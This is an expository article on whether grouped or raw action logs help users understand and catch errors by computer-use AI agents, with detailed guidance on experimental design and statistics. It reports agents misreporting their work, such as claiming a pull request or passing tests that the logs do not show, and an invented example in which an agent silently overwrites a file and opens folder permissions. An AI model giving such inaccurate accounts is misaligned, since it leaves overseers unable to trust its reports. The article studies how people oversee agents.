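# Testing whether users understand AI agents better from grouped or raw action logs

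## Raw action logs, grouped logs and what it means to understand one

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by viewing the screen, moving the pointer, clicking, typing and running commands. People give these agents chores like filing documents or comparing prices, and often leave them to work alone. What people can learn afterwards about the job depends largely on the log, which records the agent's actions, and on how the product displays it. Some products list the actions one after another. Others group them into a few steps, title each step by its purpose, and collapse the actions under the titles. Researchers have begun to test what users understand from each format, and whether the grouped one helps them catch an agent's mistakes.

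A raw log lists each of an agent's actions in order, without summarizing them. A grouped log divides the same sequence into intent-level steps. Each step is a run of actions shown as one unit and labeled with what it should achieve. Both formats differ from the agent's self-report, a message in which the agent tells the user what it did but may leave things out.

### What the agent records

Agents use a few simple types of action. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, they can click, move or drag the pointer, press keys, type text and wait. A click is a pair of pixel coordinates on a screenshot. Commercial products store more context with each action. According to Microsoft's *monitor computer use* documentation, a customer who opens a past run can see the type, coordinates, time and screenshot for every action. The customer can also see which websites and applications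 the agent visited and which credentials it used. A separate transcript includes the agent's reasoning messages.

A "raw" log is one that hasn't been summarized, but it has usually been tidied before anyone reads it. The recorder in *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models follow changes on a desktop, treats keystrokes within one second of each other as a single action, and a shortcut such as Ctrl+S as one action too. The recording tool in *OpenCUA* (2025) keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. Such tidying can greatly shorten a log. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same 16 office tasks. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and pairs of rapid clicks, cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. The agents averaged 34, partly because an agent can type a whole file in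 one action. The number of lines in a log is therefore a poor guide to how much happened.

### An invented example

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a user asks an agent to move six invoices from the Downloads folder to an Accounts folder that already holds ten files, and to tell the accountant. The agent takes twelve actions.

| Grouped log | Raw log |
|---|---|
| Collect invoices | 1. Open Downloads. 2. Filter the list. 3. Select six files. |
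| Move to Accounts | 4. Cut. 5. Open Accounts. 6. Paste. 7. Click "Replace" on a name clash. |
| Send to accountant | 8. Open sharing. 9. Set "anyone with the link can edit". 10. Copy the link. 11. Write the email. 12. Send. |

Action 7 is an error because the agent overwrites a different file in Accounts that has the same name as one of the invoices. Action 9 is harmful because the agent lets anyone with the link change the folder, when the user wanted the accountant to know about the invoices. The task still looks complete, since the invoices have moved and the accountant has an email. All three labels in the grouped log are true, but a user who reads only the labels won't learn of either problem.

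### How actions become steps

A language model usually groups the twelve lines into three steps, deciding where each one begins and ends and naming it. Wang and colleagues define a step as one or more actions that accomplish a distinguishable sub-goal, and they look for boundaries in the screenshots. A large change in the pixels, such as when the screen switches from a browser to a code editor, suggests a new step. This method alone finds too many boundaries, because zooming in on a page also changes the pixels. A language model therefore merges neighbouring segments that share a purpose. For example, adjusting a column's width, making the header bold and adding borders become "apply formatting to data sheet".

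The label has to come from context, because a raw event carries almost no meaning. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5). The system it describes compares the screenshots before and after the click and infers that the click brought an application to the front. It then groups events in two passes. The first pass finds small units of work, each of which ends when a file or page reaches a new state. It works backward because only later events can confirm that state. The second pass finds larger units, each of which begins when the user takes up a new objective. It works forward because the evidence for a new objective is in earlier events.

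Folding is the simplest part. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes user tests of Magentic-UI, a research interface for web agents in which collapsing a plan step leaves a short summary of its actions. The AI company Anthropic offers a "focus view" in its coding agent that shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of tool use and the final response. In *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user complains about the hidden details and learns that the rows stay collapsed by design until someone clicks them.

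In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe Multi-level Action Parsing (MAP), a scheme with four levels that range from clicks to purposes. They built it to compare how sighted users, blind users and agents work, not as a display for people checking an agent, but it makes explicit the choices that any grouped log involves. MAP would represent action 7 of the invoice log at each level roughly as follows.

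| Level | What it captures | Action 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The physical input | Primary click |
| Functions and consequences | What the input does in the interface, and what changes as a result | Select a button; confirm a dialog box |
| Methods | The procedure that a run of actions carries out, on what, and where | Move the invoices, in the file explorer |
| Goals | The wider outcome that several methods serve | File the invoices in Accounts |

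The overwritten file no longer appears at the second level, where the most natural entry is that the agent confirmed a dialog. At the third, the click has no entry of its own. By design, menus and dialogs do not start a new segment in MAP, and a confirmation takes the label of the procedure it supports. This is sensible for comparing behaviour, which doesn't require a separate step for every "OK", but it means that a person checking the agent's work can miss the one click that destroyed something. MAP's vocabulary has a similar effect. Its thirteen named methods include "open", "edit", "filter" and "move" but not "share", so a change of permissions would have to go under something like "edit" or count as unknown.

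Simple rules assign the operations and functions. A language model picks most of the other labels from fixed lists and writes the goals in free text. To check the result, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues annotated 30 logs by hand, 2,342 actions in all. MAP's labels matched theirs on 77.3% to 87.3% of actions, depending on the field, and on 79.5% for the method field. The researchers then inspected 136 method-level errors. MAP had drawn the right boundaries but chosen the wrong name in only 6.6% of them. In the rest, it had shifted a boundary between steps (38.2%), merged two steps (36.8%) or split one (18.4%).

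Many of these are disagreements between two reasonable readings. When a user opens a "Save As" dialog and then changes the file's format, opening the dialog could belong to the previous step or to the conversion that follows. After two researchers had worked independently on three pilot logs and settled their instructions, one researcher drew most of the reference boundaries alone. The figures therefore measure how closely MAP matches one way of dividing the logs, and another careful person might have divided them differently. Agreement on methods was also lowest, at 63.4%, for a set of agent logs that averaged almost 200 actions each. That set contained only five logs and its results varied widely, but readers most need good grouping when logs are long.

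The placement of group boundaries can also affect what a reader sees. MAP starts a new method when the active application changes, so it would separate the sharing actions in the invoice log from the email. A log grouped at that level might include a step called "Share Accounts folder", which at least gives the user a reason to ask who it was shared with. The sharing is hidden only when it is grouped with the email under one goal, such as "Send to accountant".

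Checking whether labels fit their actions does not settle this. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge each step in agents' workflows, and it found the actions consistent with the label 95.6% of the time. The same model had written the labels, though the researchers largely agreed with its judgments when they checked manually. A bigger problem is that "Move to Accounts" would pass this check, because all four of its actions serve that purpose, including the one that overwrote a file. It would be more informative to measure how much detail the grouping preserves, and Jiang and colleagues come closer to doing so. Their method reconstructed 74.9% of the steps in recorded work, compared with 30.3% for the strongest earlier method, but still missed about a quarter.

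### Four kinds of understanding

Whether users "understand" a log is ambiguous, because a person may have any of four things without the others.

Users can know what an agent did, and in what order, without knowing the resulting state, which is the condition in which the agent left the files, accounts and settings. *cua-speedrun* uses separate symbols for the two. An agent starts from an initial state s⁰ and produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of its actions, and a final state sᵀ. Someone who has read all twelve invoice actions knows τ. To work out sᵀ, they must also remember that Accounts held ten files, add six, and realize that "Replace" removed one, which leaves fifteen. A log can also be misleading about the state. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed that only two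 had been added.

To spot a problem, a user also needs a standard to judge the actions against. A user may know that the agent chose "anyone with the link can edit" and see nothing wrong with it. The standard is partly personal. Another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants noticed that the agent had found only five of six relevant recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Researchers who want to score detection have to decide in advance what counts as a problem.

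The last of the four is the feeling of understanding, a person's own sense of having followed what the agent did. It is the easiest to measure, since researchers can simply ask, but it may not match the other three. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) collected several kinds of evidence. Participants explained aloud what the agent did and why, and the researchers graded the depth of the explanations. They also counted the issues participants detected, and had participants rate on a seven-point scale how well they could understand the AI and detect its errors. Ratings alone would have captured only the feeling of understanding. The main gains in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) were self-reported. The participants, 14 researchers who reviewed long agent runs, said that decisions were more transparent and the workload lower when a branching tree of the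 agent's decisions accompanied the transcript. Those reports are useful, but they do not establish that the participants knew more about the runs or would have caught more mistakes.

### The case for grouping and the case against

The argument for grouping starts from the difficulty people have reading raw logs. Before building their system, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for between less than half an hour and more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why, and they commonly spent an hour or two making sense of a run. Part of the difficulty was length, and part was that a log follows the order of events, while the reader's question may concern two results that lie hours apart or a direction that the agent dropped. In the Magentic-UI study, nine of 12 participants found the stream of reasoning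 text, screenshots and plans verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful units.

People given such a log do not read it all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rough judgement rather than full review. This weakens the most obvious argument for the raw log, which is that it contains everything. Action 9 is easy to find among twelve lines, but a tired reader may never reach an action like it in a log of several hundred. A short list of steps could at least show them where to look.

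The argument against grouping is that labels describe what the agent was trying to do, while mistakes tend to lie in how it did it. One of Suh and colleagues' interviewees found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. The label "Run the experiment" would fit either version. Another interviewee had confirmed that the agent followed the intended plan, and only later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants who accepted an incorrect answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A grouped log shows the process at the level of detail where it is most likely to seem reasonable.

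Keeping the actions one click away helps only if users click, and a label that raises no suspicion gives them little reason to. But the objection to grouping applies to labels that state only a purpose. "Move to Accounts (1 existing file replaced)" also includes the side effect, and still fits on one line. To write such a label, a system must track what each action changed, which MAP attempts at its second level, and judge which changes the user would want to know about. The second task is much harder, because a replaced file may be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted.

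## Setting up a fair comparison of the two log formats

To learn whether grouping helps, researchers have to show people the same agent runs in different formats and keep everything else the same. This is hard because grouping hides actions, adds labels that may be wrong and often requires extra clicks, all at once. An experiment with only two formats cannot separate the effects of these changes.

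### The four conditions

Comparing four versions of each log can separate most of these effects. The table shows how the step "Move to Accounts" from the invoice example would look in each.

| Condition | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Raw only | Actions 4 to 7, including the click on "Replace", with no label |
| Grouped only | The label "Move to Accounts", which does not open |
| Grouped with openable details | The same label, which opens to show actions 4 to 7 |
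| Grouped with checked labels | An openable label that a person has compared with the actions and corrected if it was wrong |

Comparing the grouped-only log with the openable one measures the effect of losing detail. Nobody in the grouped-only condition can find the overwritten file, however carefully they read. If people with openable groups also miss it, the detail was available but didn't help them, and a record of their clicks will show whether they opened the step.

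The raw log and the openable log contain the same actions, so missing information cannot explain a difference in results between them. Having to open groups may make people miss more, but the labels may help them decide where to look, and these two effects could cancel out. A fifth version, with the labels as headings above actions that are always visible, would separate the effects because it only adds labels to the raw log and only removes the need to open groups from the openable log.

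Comparing generated labels with checked ones measures the harm that wrong labels do. Researchers need to decide whether the checker should only correct false labels or also add missing details. Correcting false labels alone would leave the invoice labels unchanged. Adding "(1 existing file replaced)" would test more informative labels, which is a different question. Material written by hand can also be wrong. For their interface tests, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations themselves but repeated the agent's account even where it was wrong.

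Unless a study includes a condition with checked labels, it partly measures the quality of the model that produced them. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model picks out the web pages and passages behind an agent's answer. Two annotators reviewed the 532 passages it had highlighted and judged 446 valid. The rest, about one in six, were irrelevant or not on the page. A better model would make fewer such errors, which might change the results of a user test even if the log format stayed the same.

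### Why a better interface is not a test of grouping

Researchers who build a new log display usually improve several things at once to make it as useful as possible. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) tested AgentTrace, an interface with a timeline of grouped steps, but also separate views of permissions, affected resources and lasting changes. The final Magentic-UI design added highlights, links, ticked requirements and a list of assumptions. Such tests can show that the whole interface works, but not what grouping contributed, or even whether it helped.

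Suppose people find 50% of planted errors with a raw log and 65% with a new interface that groups the actions and warns about overwritten files. Grouping might account for all 15 points. The warnings could equally have added 25 points while grouping took away 10, in which case the designers should keep the warnings and drop the groups.

The simplest remedy is to give both formats the same information. If the grouped log includes a warning about the overwritten file, the raw log should include the same warning beside action 7. Researchers who also want to study the warnings can use a factorial design with four versions: raw and grouped logs, each with and without warnings. They can then estimate the effect of grouping both with and without warnings, and see whether it differs. For example, grouping might be harmful only when nothing in the label indicates a problem.

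The baseline needs as much care as the new format. Peng and Li's participants compared AgentTrace with a chat-style summary and a simplified log, neither of which was a raw log in the sense used here. The two formats can also differ in legibility by accident. In the *HANSEL* user test, participants operated the interfaces by remote control over Zoom, and six said that they had opened pages in an external browser because the embedded ones were too small to read. A grouped log takes up less of the screen than a raw one, and if the designers use the spare room for bigger screenshots, the formats will differ in screenshot size as well as grouping.

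### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) distinguishes real-time monitoring, in which developers watch an agent and intervene as it works, from post-hoc review, in which they evaluate and correct its output afterwards. Users read logs in both situations, but post-hoc review allows a much cleaner comparison because everyone can read the same record.

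Participants in a live session can change what the agent does. If someone stops the agent at action 7, the study can't test whether they would have noticed a problem at action 9. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on the live web. The strategy more reliably affected whether participants encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them once the actions were visible. If a live comparison of log formats found less damage with one format, researchers would still have to work out whether participants had noticed more problems or the agent had done less wrong.

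People watching an agent live also have to follow the log and the screen at the same time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that a common split-screen layout forced participants to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser. A format that works well for studying a finished log may therefore work badly for people who only glance at it while the agent runs.

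Testing only finished logs can't show whether a format helps people stop an agent in time. But people may not supervise agents closely while they run. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several interviewees did not always read an agent's displayed reasoning closely, and one felt that following it too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI". In the study's survey, 70.1% of respondents paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Researchers should therefore give all participants the same description of what is at stake in the task.

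### Reading time and access to the application

With a fixed reading time, such as five minutes, the score reflects how much people can learn from a format in that time. A long raw log may then score lower only because nobody reaches the end. With unlimited time, people can finish, but one format may score higher because it holds their attention for longer, so researchers need to report reading time along with accuracy.

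The time participants spend can greatly affect whether they find a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error that passed the visible checks. Participants could move on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that longer reading leads to more discoveries. A log study can avoid this ambiguity by stopping the clock when the participant first reports a problem. A generous time limit, with a record of who reached it, is a reasonable compromise between giving everyone a fixed time and letting them take as long as they like.

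Researchers must also decide whether participants may look at anything besides the log. In the invoice example, someone who opens the sharing settings or counts the files in Accounts may discover a problem whichever log they read. These checks are sensible, but they reduce the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

The *HANSEL* test compared the system with an ordinary chat interface, showed the agent's step-by-step record in both, and let participants use outside search engines. Of the 42 trials answered correctly with the chat interface, participants completed only 2 without leaving it, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. In nearly a quarter of those 42 trials, they went straight to an external browser and redid the task. Accuracy with the chat interface therefore partly measured how well people could search the web. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who also allowed free use of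 a browser, suspected that redoing the tasks had narrowed the difference in performance between their two conditions.

Researchers should take the application away if they want to test what people understand from a log, but leave it available if they want to test whether the format matters in practice. One session can do both if participants first commit to a judgement from the log alone, then open the application and revise it. The first answers show the effect of the format, and the revised answers show how much of that effect remains after an ordinary check of the application.

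### Rotating logs across formats

Someone who has found an overwritten file in a raw log will remember it when they see the same log grouped. Peng and Li's 12 participants inspected every scenario in both interfaces, in a counterbalanced order. Counterbalancing spreads the advantage of a second look across the two interfaces but doesn't remove it. The advantage may also be unequal, since people probably learn more from one interface than from the other.

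Giving each format its own set of logs creates a different problem, because some errors are much easier to find than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of participants who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A format that happened to get the easier logs would look better than it is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of three summary designs has this weakness, since each design was tested on its own tasks.

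The usual solution is a rotation called a Latin square. *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers*, an experiment on reading, used one so that every word appeared in all six conditions but each participant saw it only once. For four logs and four formats, the researchers divide participants into four groups:

| | Log A | Log B | Log C | Log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Raw | Grouped only | Openable | Checked |
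| Group 2 | Grouped only | Openable | Checked | Raw |
| Group 3 | Openable | Checked | Raw | Grouped only |
| Group 4 | Checked | Raw | Grouped only | Openable |

Every participant uses all four formats and never sees the same log twice. An unusually hard log counts equally against each format. A full study would use several logs in each column.

The order of the logs needs to be randomized separately. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. If everyone had used a raw log first and a grouped log second, grouping would have seemed to raise the rate by almost 24 percentage points. The preceding task may matter too. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These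 numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to put faulty and sound logs in a regular pattern.

*HANSEL* used a simpler rotation for two interfaces. Its eight tasks formed four matched pairs, and its 14 participants alternated between the interfaces, with half starting on each. Everyone took the tasks in the same order, with correct and incorrect answers in a fixed sequence. The fixed order doesn't favour either interface, but it makes the effect of a task's difficulty impossible to separate from the effect of its position, because people were more tired or practised by the later tasks. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) drew a new random set of 10 real and 10 generated images for each session from a pool of 210. Few teams could prepare 210 agent logs, but they could draw from a smaller pool in the same way.

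Even with rotation, a participant who has just read a raw log knows what sort of thing agents do between the labels, and may open more groups as a result. If researchers expect this effect to be large, they should give each person only one format, which will require more participants.

### Allowing for differences between people and between logs

Eight judgements from one person are not independent, because they all depend on that person's skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that a log study should ask participants how well they know the task. Different people's judgements of the same log also tend to resemble each other, because some errors are harder for everyone to find.

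A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both. It predicts the chance of a correct judgement from the format, while letting each person be more or less skilled and each log more or less difficult. If p is the probability that person i judges log j correctly, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + uᵢ + vⱼ + (aᵢ + bⱼ)G

G is 0 for a raw log and 1 for a grouped one. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which the model uses because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. β₀ is the baseline log-odds with a raw log, and β₁ is the average effect of grouping, which the study is designed to estimate. A rise from 50% to 65% in the chance of a correct answer corresponds to a β₁ of about 0.62. uᵢ is the person's skill and vⱼ is the log's ease. aᵢ and bⱼ let the effect of grouping vary across people and logs.

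Leaving out bⱼ is risky because grouping may be more useful on some logs than on others, and rotation balances only the logs' difficulty. Grouping might help a lot with 300 repetitive actions but mislead users when a harmless-sounding label hides a deleted file. A team that happened to pick logs of one kind would find a difference that doesn't exist in general, and recruiting more people would only make the team more confident in it. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) reports that when an analysis ignores variation between stimuli (here, the logs), its false positive rate can rise toward 100% as participants are added. The remedy is to treat stimuli as random effects, meaning as a sample of those the researchers could have chosen.

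The *HANSEL* analysis treated participants this way but gave each task a fixed effect, so its result applies more to those eight tasks than to web tasks in general. Eight tasks may have been too few to do otherwise. Complex logistic models need a lot of data. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which even a very simple one needed at least 50 clusters of 50 observations for reliable estimates. Here each participant would be a cluster, and 50 agent logs are too many to read in one sitting. Researchers can simulate data from their planned design before recruiting, and simplify the model if it fails to recover the effect they built into the data.

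### How many people a study needs

Suppose a team wants to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

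The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 167. A common refinement pools the two rates when calculating the 5% threshold and gives 170.

If each person judges eight faulty logs in one format, the team must correct for how similar that person's answers are. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in judgements that lies between people. If it is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. The team then needs 170 × 1.7 = 289 judgements per condition, or 37 people, which makes 74 people for two formats. Participants must also read some logs without faults so that the team can count false alarms. If they read eight of these too, a session lasts 80 minutes at five minutes per log.

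Rotation reduces the number of people needed. If each person reads four faulty logs in each format, skilled people raise the scores for both formats, so the differences between people largely cancel. The requirement drops to 170 × (1 − 0.1) = 153 judgements per format, which 39 people in total can supply.

Both calculations assume that grouping has the same effect on every log, which is unlikely. As *Power contours* (2019) points out, when many participants see the same stimuli, the number of stimuli limits a study's power even if the number of participants is infinite. Suppose grouping helps by 15 points on average, but the benefit varies between logs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight logs, the estimated average has a standard error of at least 15/√8 = 5.3 points, and power can't rise much above 80% however many people take part. With sixteen logs, the limit is about 98%.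 A team that has already recruited 40 people may therefore gain more from preparing eight new logs than from recruiting 40 more people.

Reaction-time experiments in psychology can use many more stimuli than log studies can. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for these experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 words. Reading 40 agent logs at five minutes each would take each participant over three hours. The 1,600 figure doesn't transfer directly to log studies, since reaction times and detection rates vary in different ways, but it gives a sense of how small most log studies are.

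### What a null result shows

The controlled Magentic-UI study had 12 participants and estimated a standardized difference in accuracy of 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain in accuracy. To detect a standardized paired difference of 0.18 with 80% power, a study would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.18² = 242 people, or 245 after a small-sample correction. A study with 12 people could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 or larger.

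(The figure of 245 assumes that 0.18 is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues standardized by the average spread within the two conditions. The two measures agree if each person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, about 99 people would be enough.)

*HANSEL* also found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants gave the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with the new system and 42 of 56 with the ordinary one. When the agent's answer was wrong, the counts were 19 and 17 out of 28. The new system's estimated effect on the log-odds of a right answer (β₁) was 0.71 with a standard error of 0.67, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 2.0. Given 75% accuracy with the ordinary system, that interval corresponds to roughly 62% to 96% with the new one. The study was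 too small for this result to show that the two interfaces are equally good.

To show that two formats perform about equally, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant, such as 10 percentage points. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of 10 points or more and the other to rule out a gain that large. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points, which establishes equivalence within the margin. For the *HANSEL* trials with wrong answers, a simple interval that ignores repeated judgements by the same person runs from about −14 to +28 points, so those trials establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

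Showing that the two formats are equivalent takes many participants. With a detection rate of 50% in both formats and an equivalence margin of 10 points, 80% power takes about 429 independent judgements per condition. After applying the design effect of 1.7, this comes to 92 people per condition, compared with 37 for detecting a 15-point difference. A company that only wants to know whether its grouped log is no worse than the raw one needs only one of the two tests, which takes 66 people per condition.

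The margin should depend on how serious the missed errors would be. Ten extra misses in every hundred may be tolerable if the errors are badly formatted spreadsheets, but probably not if they are payments to the wrong account. Halving the margin from 10 to 5 percentage points roughly quadruples the required sample size, to about 365 people per condition.

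## Asking users what the agent did

A simple way to test whether people have understood a log is to ask them factual questions about the agent's actions and mark their answers against the true log. People can answer correctly if they know what happened, even if they don't notice that anything is wrong.

### Writing the questions

Researchers should write the questions from the raw log before seeing any labels or summaries. Someone who has just read the grouped invoice log will tend to ask about collecting, moving and sending, because the labels name those events, and will be less likely to ask about the name clash. That would give people who read the grouped log an advantage on the test.

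The questions should cover single actions, the order of actions, their causes, actions that the agent did not take, and the overall purpose. For the invoice example, they could look like this:

| Kind | Question | Correct answer | Do the three labels answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Which access setting did the agent choose for the folder? | Anyone with the link can edit | No |
| Order | Did the agent contact the accountant before or after it moved the invoices? | After | Yes |
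| Cause | Why did the agent click "Replace"? | Accounts already held a file with the same name | No |
| Action not taken | Did the agent open any of the invoices before it moved them? | No | No |
| Overall purpose | What was the job for? | To file the invoices and tell the accountant | Yes |

Someone who sees only the step labels can answer two of the five questions. If the steps can be opened, they can answer all five, but only after opening the right ones. The labels show the order of two actions only when the actions fall in different steps, so a reader can't tell from the labels whether the agent changed the sharing setting before it wrote the email.

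An average score therefore depends on the mix of questions. The grouped log would look much better on a test made up mostly of purpose questions than on one made up mostly of questions about single actions. Researchers should fix the mix in advance and report a separate score for each kind of question.

Purpose questions are also weak because the user's original request often gives away the answer. Researchers can check for this by giving the questions to a few people who have read the request but not the log. If those people do much better than chance on a question, it doesn't test what people learn from the log.

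Questions about actions the agent didn't take are harder to write, because there are endless possibilities. The agent's plan is a good source. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its self-report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. One agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no such action. Another reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. "Did the agent run the tests?" is a good question about a session like this, because users could easily answer yes when the correct answer is no.

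The answer key needs checking too. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of how well people understand code written with AI help, used questions generated by a language model. The researchers checked whether the correct options appeared in each participant's code and whether the wrong options were absent. At least 98% of the questions they checked this way passed. A team can run the same check on an agent's log by searching it for every option. It should also have two people independently answer all the questions from the full log before any participant sees them.

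In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had to correct their answer key after their user test. They had written 14 or 15 questions about each of four agent runs. They dropped one question because it had no correct answer, and accepted a second reading of two others. These changes are small, but a team that alters the key after seeing the answers could unintentionally favour one format.

### Wording that favours one format

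A question that repeats a step label is easier for people who have seen the label. Suppose researchers ask what the agent did after it moved the invoices to Accounts, and the correct option is "Sent them to the accountant". Someone with the grouped log can find "Move to Accounts" and match the next label to the correct option. Someone with the raw log has to work out that five actions, starting with opening a sharing menu, sent the invoices to the accountant. The person with the grouped log may answer correctly and still wrongly believe that the agent attached the invoices to the email.

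A question can also be biased toward the raw log. Anyone with that log can easily answer "What did the agent do immediately after Paste?" by scanning for the word "Paste". A fairer version would avoid words from either log and ask what the agent did once the invoices were in their new place, with options such as "contacted someone about them" and "deleted the originals".

A set of questions can favour a format even if no single question does. Zhao and colleagues asked about overall activity, time breakdown, output files, terminal actions and debugging, which closely match the separate tabs or panels in their own interface, AgentGUI. Participants answered each question about time an average of 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI, which has a chart of time, than with the other interface, which had only message timestamps. Such questions are reasonable if users want to know where the time went.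 But a team that started from the log, or from a list of questions that users had asked, might have chosen a different set.

### Scoring the answers

With multiple-choice questions, people get some answers right by luck. The usual correction subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers:

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers, and k is the number of options per question. With four options, someone who guesses at random gets, on average, one right for every three wrong, so the correction brings their expected score to zero. A person with 14 right and 6 wrong scores 14 − 6/3 = 12.

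If everyone answers every question, correcting scores for guessing makes little difference to a comparison of formats. With four options per question, it increases every difference between scores by a third and leaves their order unchanged. The correction matters more when people can decline to answer. Suppose two people each know 8 of 20 answers. One guesses the remaining 12 and gets 3 right, for an uncorrected score of 11. The other chooses "cannot tell" 12 times and scores 8. After correction, both score 8.

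A "cannot tell" option is especially useful for testing grouped logs, because it is sometimes the best answer. A person who sees only "Send to accountant" can't know which access setting the agent chose. Someone who answers "cannot tell" recognizes this, while someone who answers "only the accountant can view" is assuming. Researchers should report the shares of right, wrong and "cannot tell" answers separately, because scoring both of these responses as zero would hide the difference. In the version with groups that participants can open, "cannot tell" means that the participant didn't find an answer that was available.

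The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. A misleading label can make this assumption false. Most people who have read only "Move to Accounts" will probably say no when asked whether the agent overwrote anything. If someone gets two of ten such yes/no questions right, their corrected score is 2 − 8 = −6. Researchers shouldn't round this up to zero, because a score well below chance is evidence that the format gave people a false belief.

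### How much of the log a self-report contains

It is possible to measure how much information a summary contains without testing any readers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for self-reports, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in total. A language model divided each self-report into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated omission, the share of actions that no claim referred to:

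Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|

L is the log, R is the self-report, and |L| is the number of actions in the log. Omission is 0 when the report refers to every action and 1 when it refers to none. The mean was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a self-report, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

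The formula makes high omission scores like these almost inevitable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. Even a claim such as "I updated all twelve test files" would count as a reference to only one action. By the same formula, the grouped invoice log would have an omission score of at least 0.75, because it has three labels for twelve actions, even though every action belongs under one of the labels.

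The researchers also measured recoverability, or how much of the log a language model could rebuild from the report alone. The model listed the types of action that the report implied, choosing from six, such as reading, writing and executing. The researchers compared the number of actions of each type with the log and calculated F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) with recall (the share of logged actions that the model listed). The mean F1 over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

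The length of a session also limits this score. The researchers had told the model not to pad its list with actions that an agent would plausibly have taken. If it listed four actions for a session of 59, all of them correct, its precision would be perfect, but its F1 would be only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13. A higher score wouldn't show much understanding either, because the score doesn't depend on which files the agent changed or in what order.

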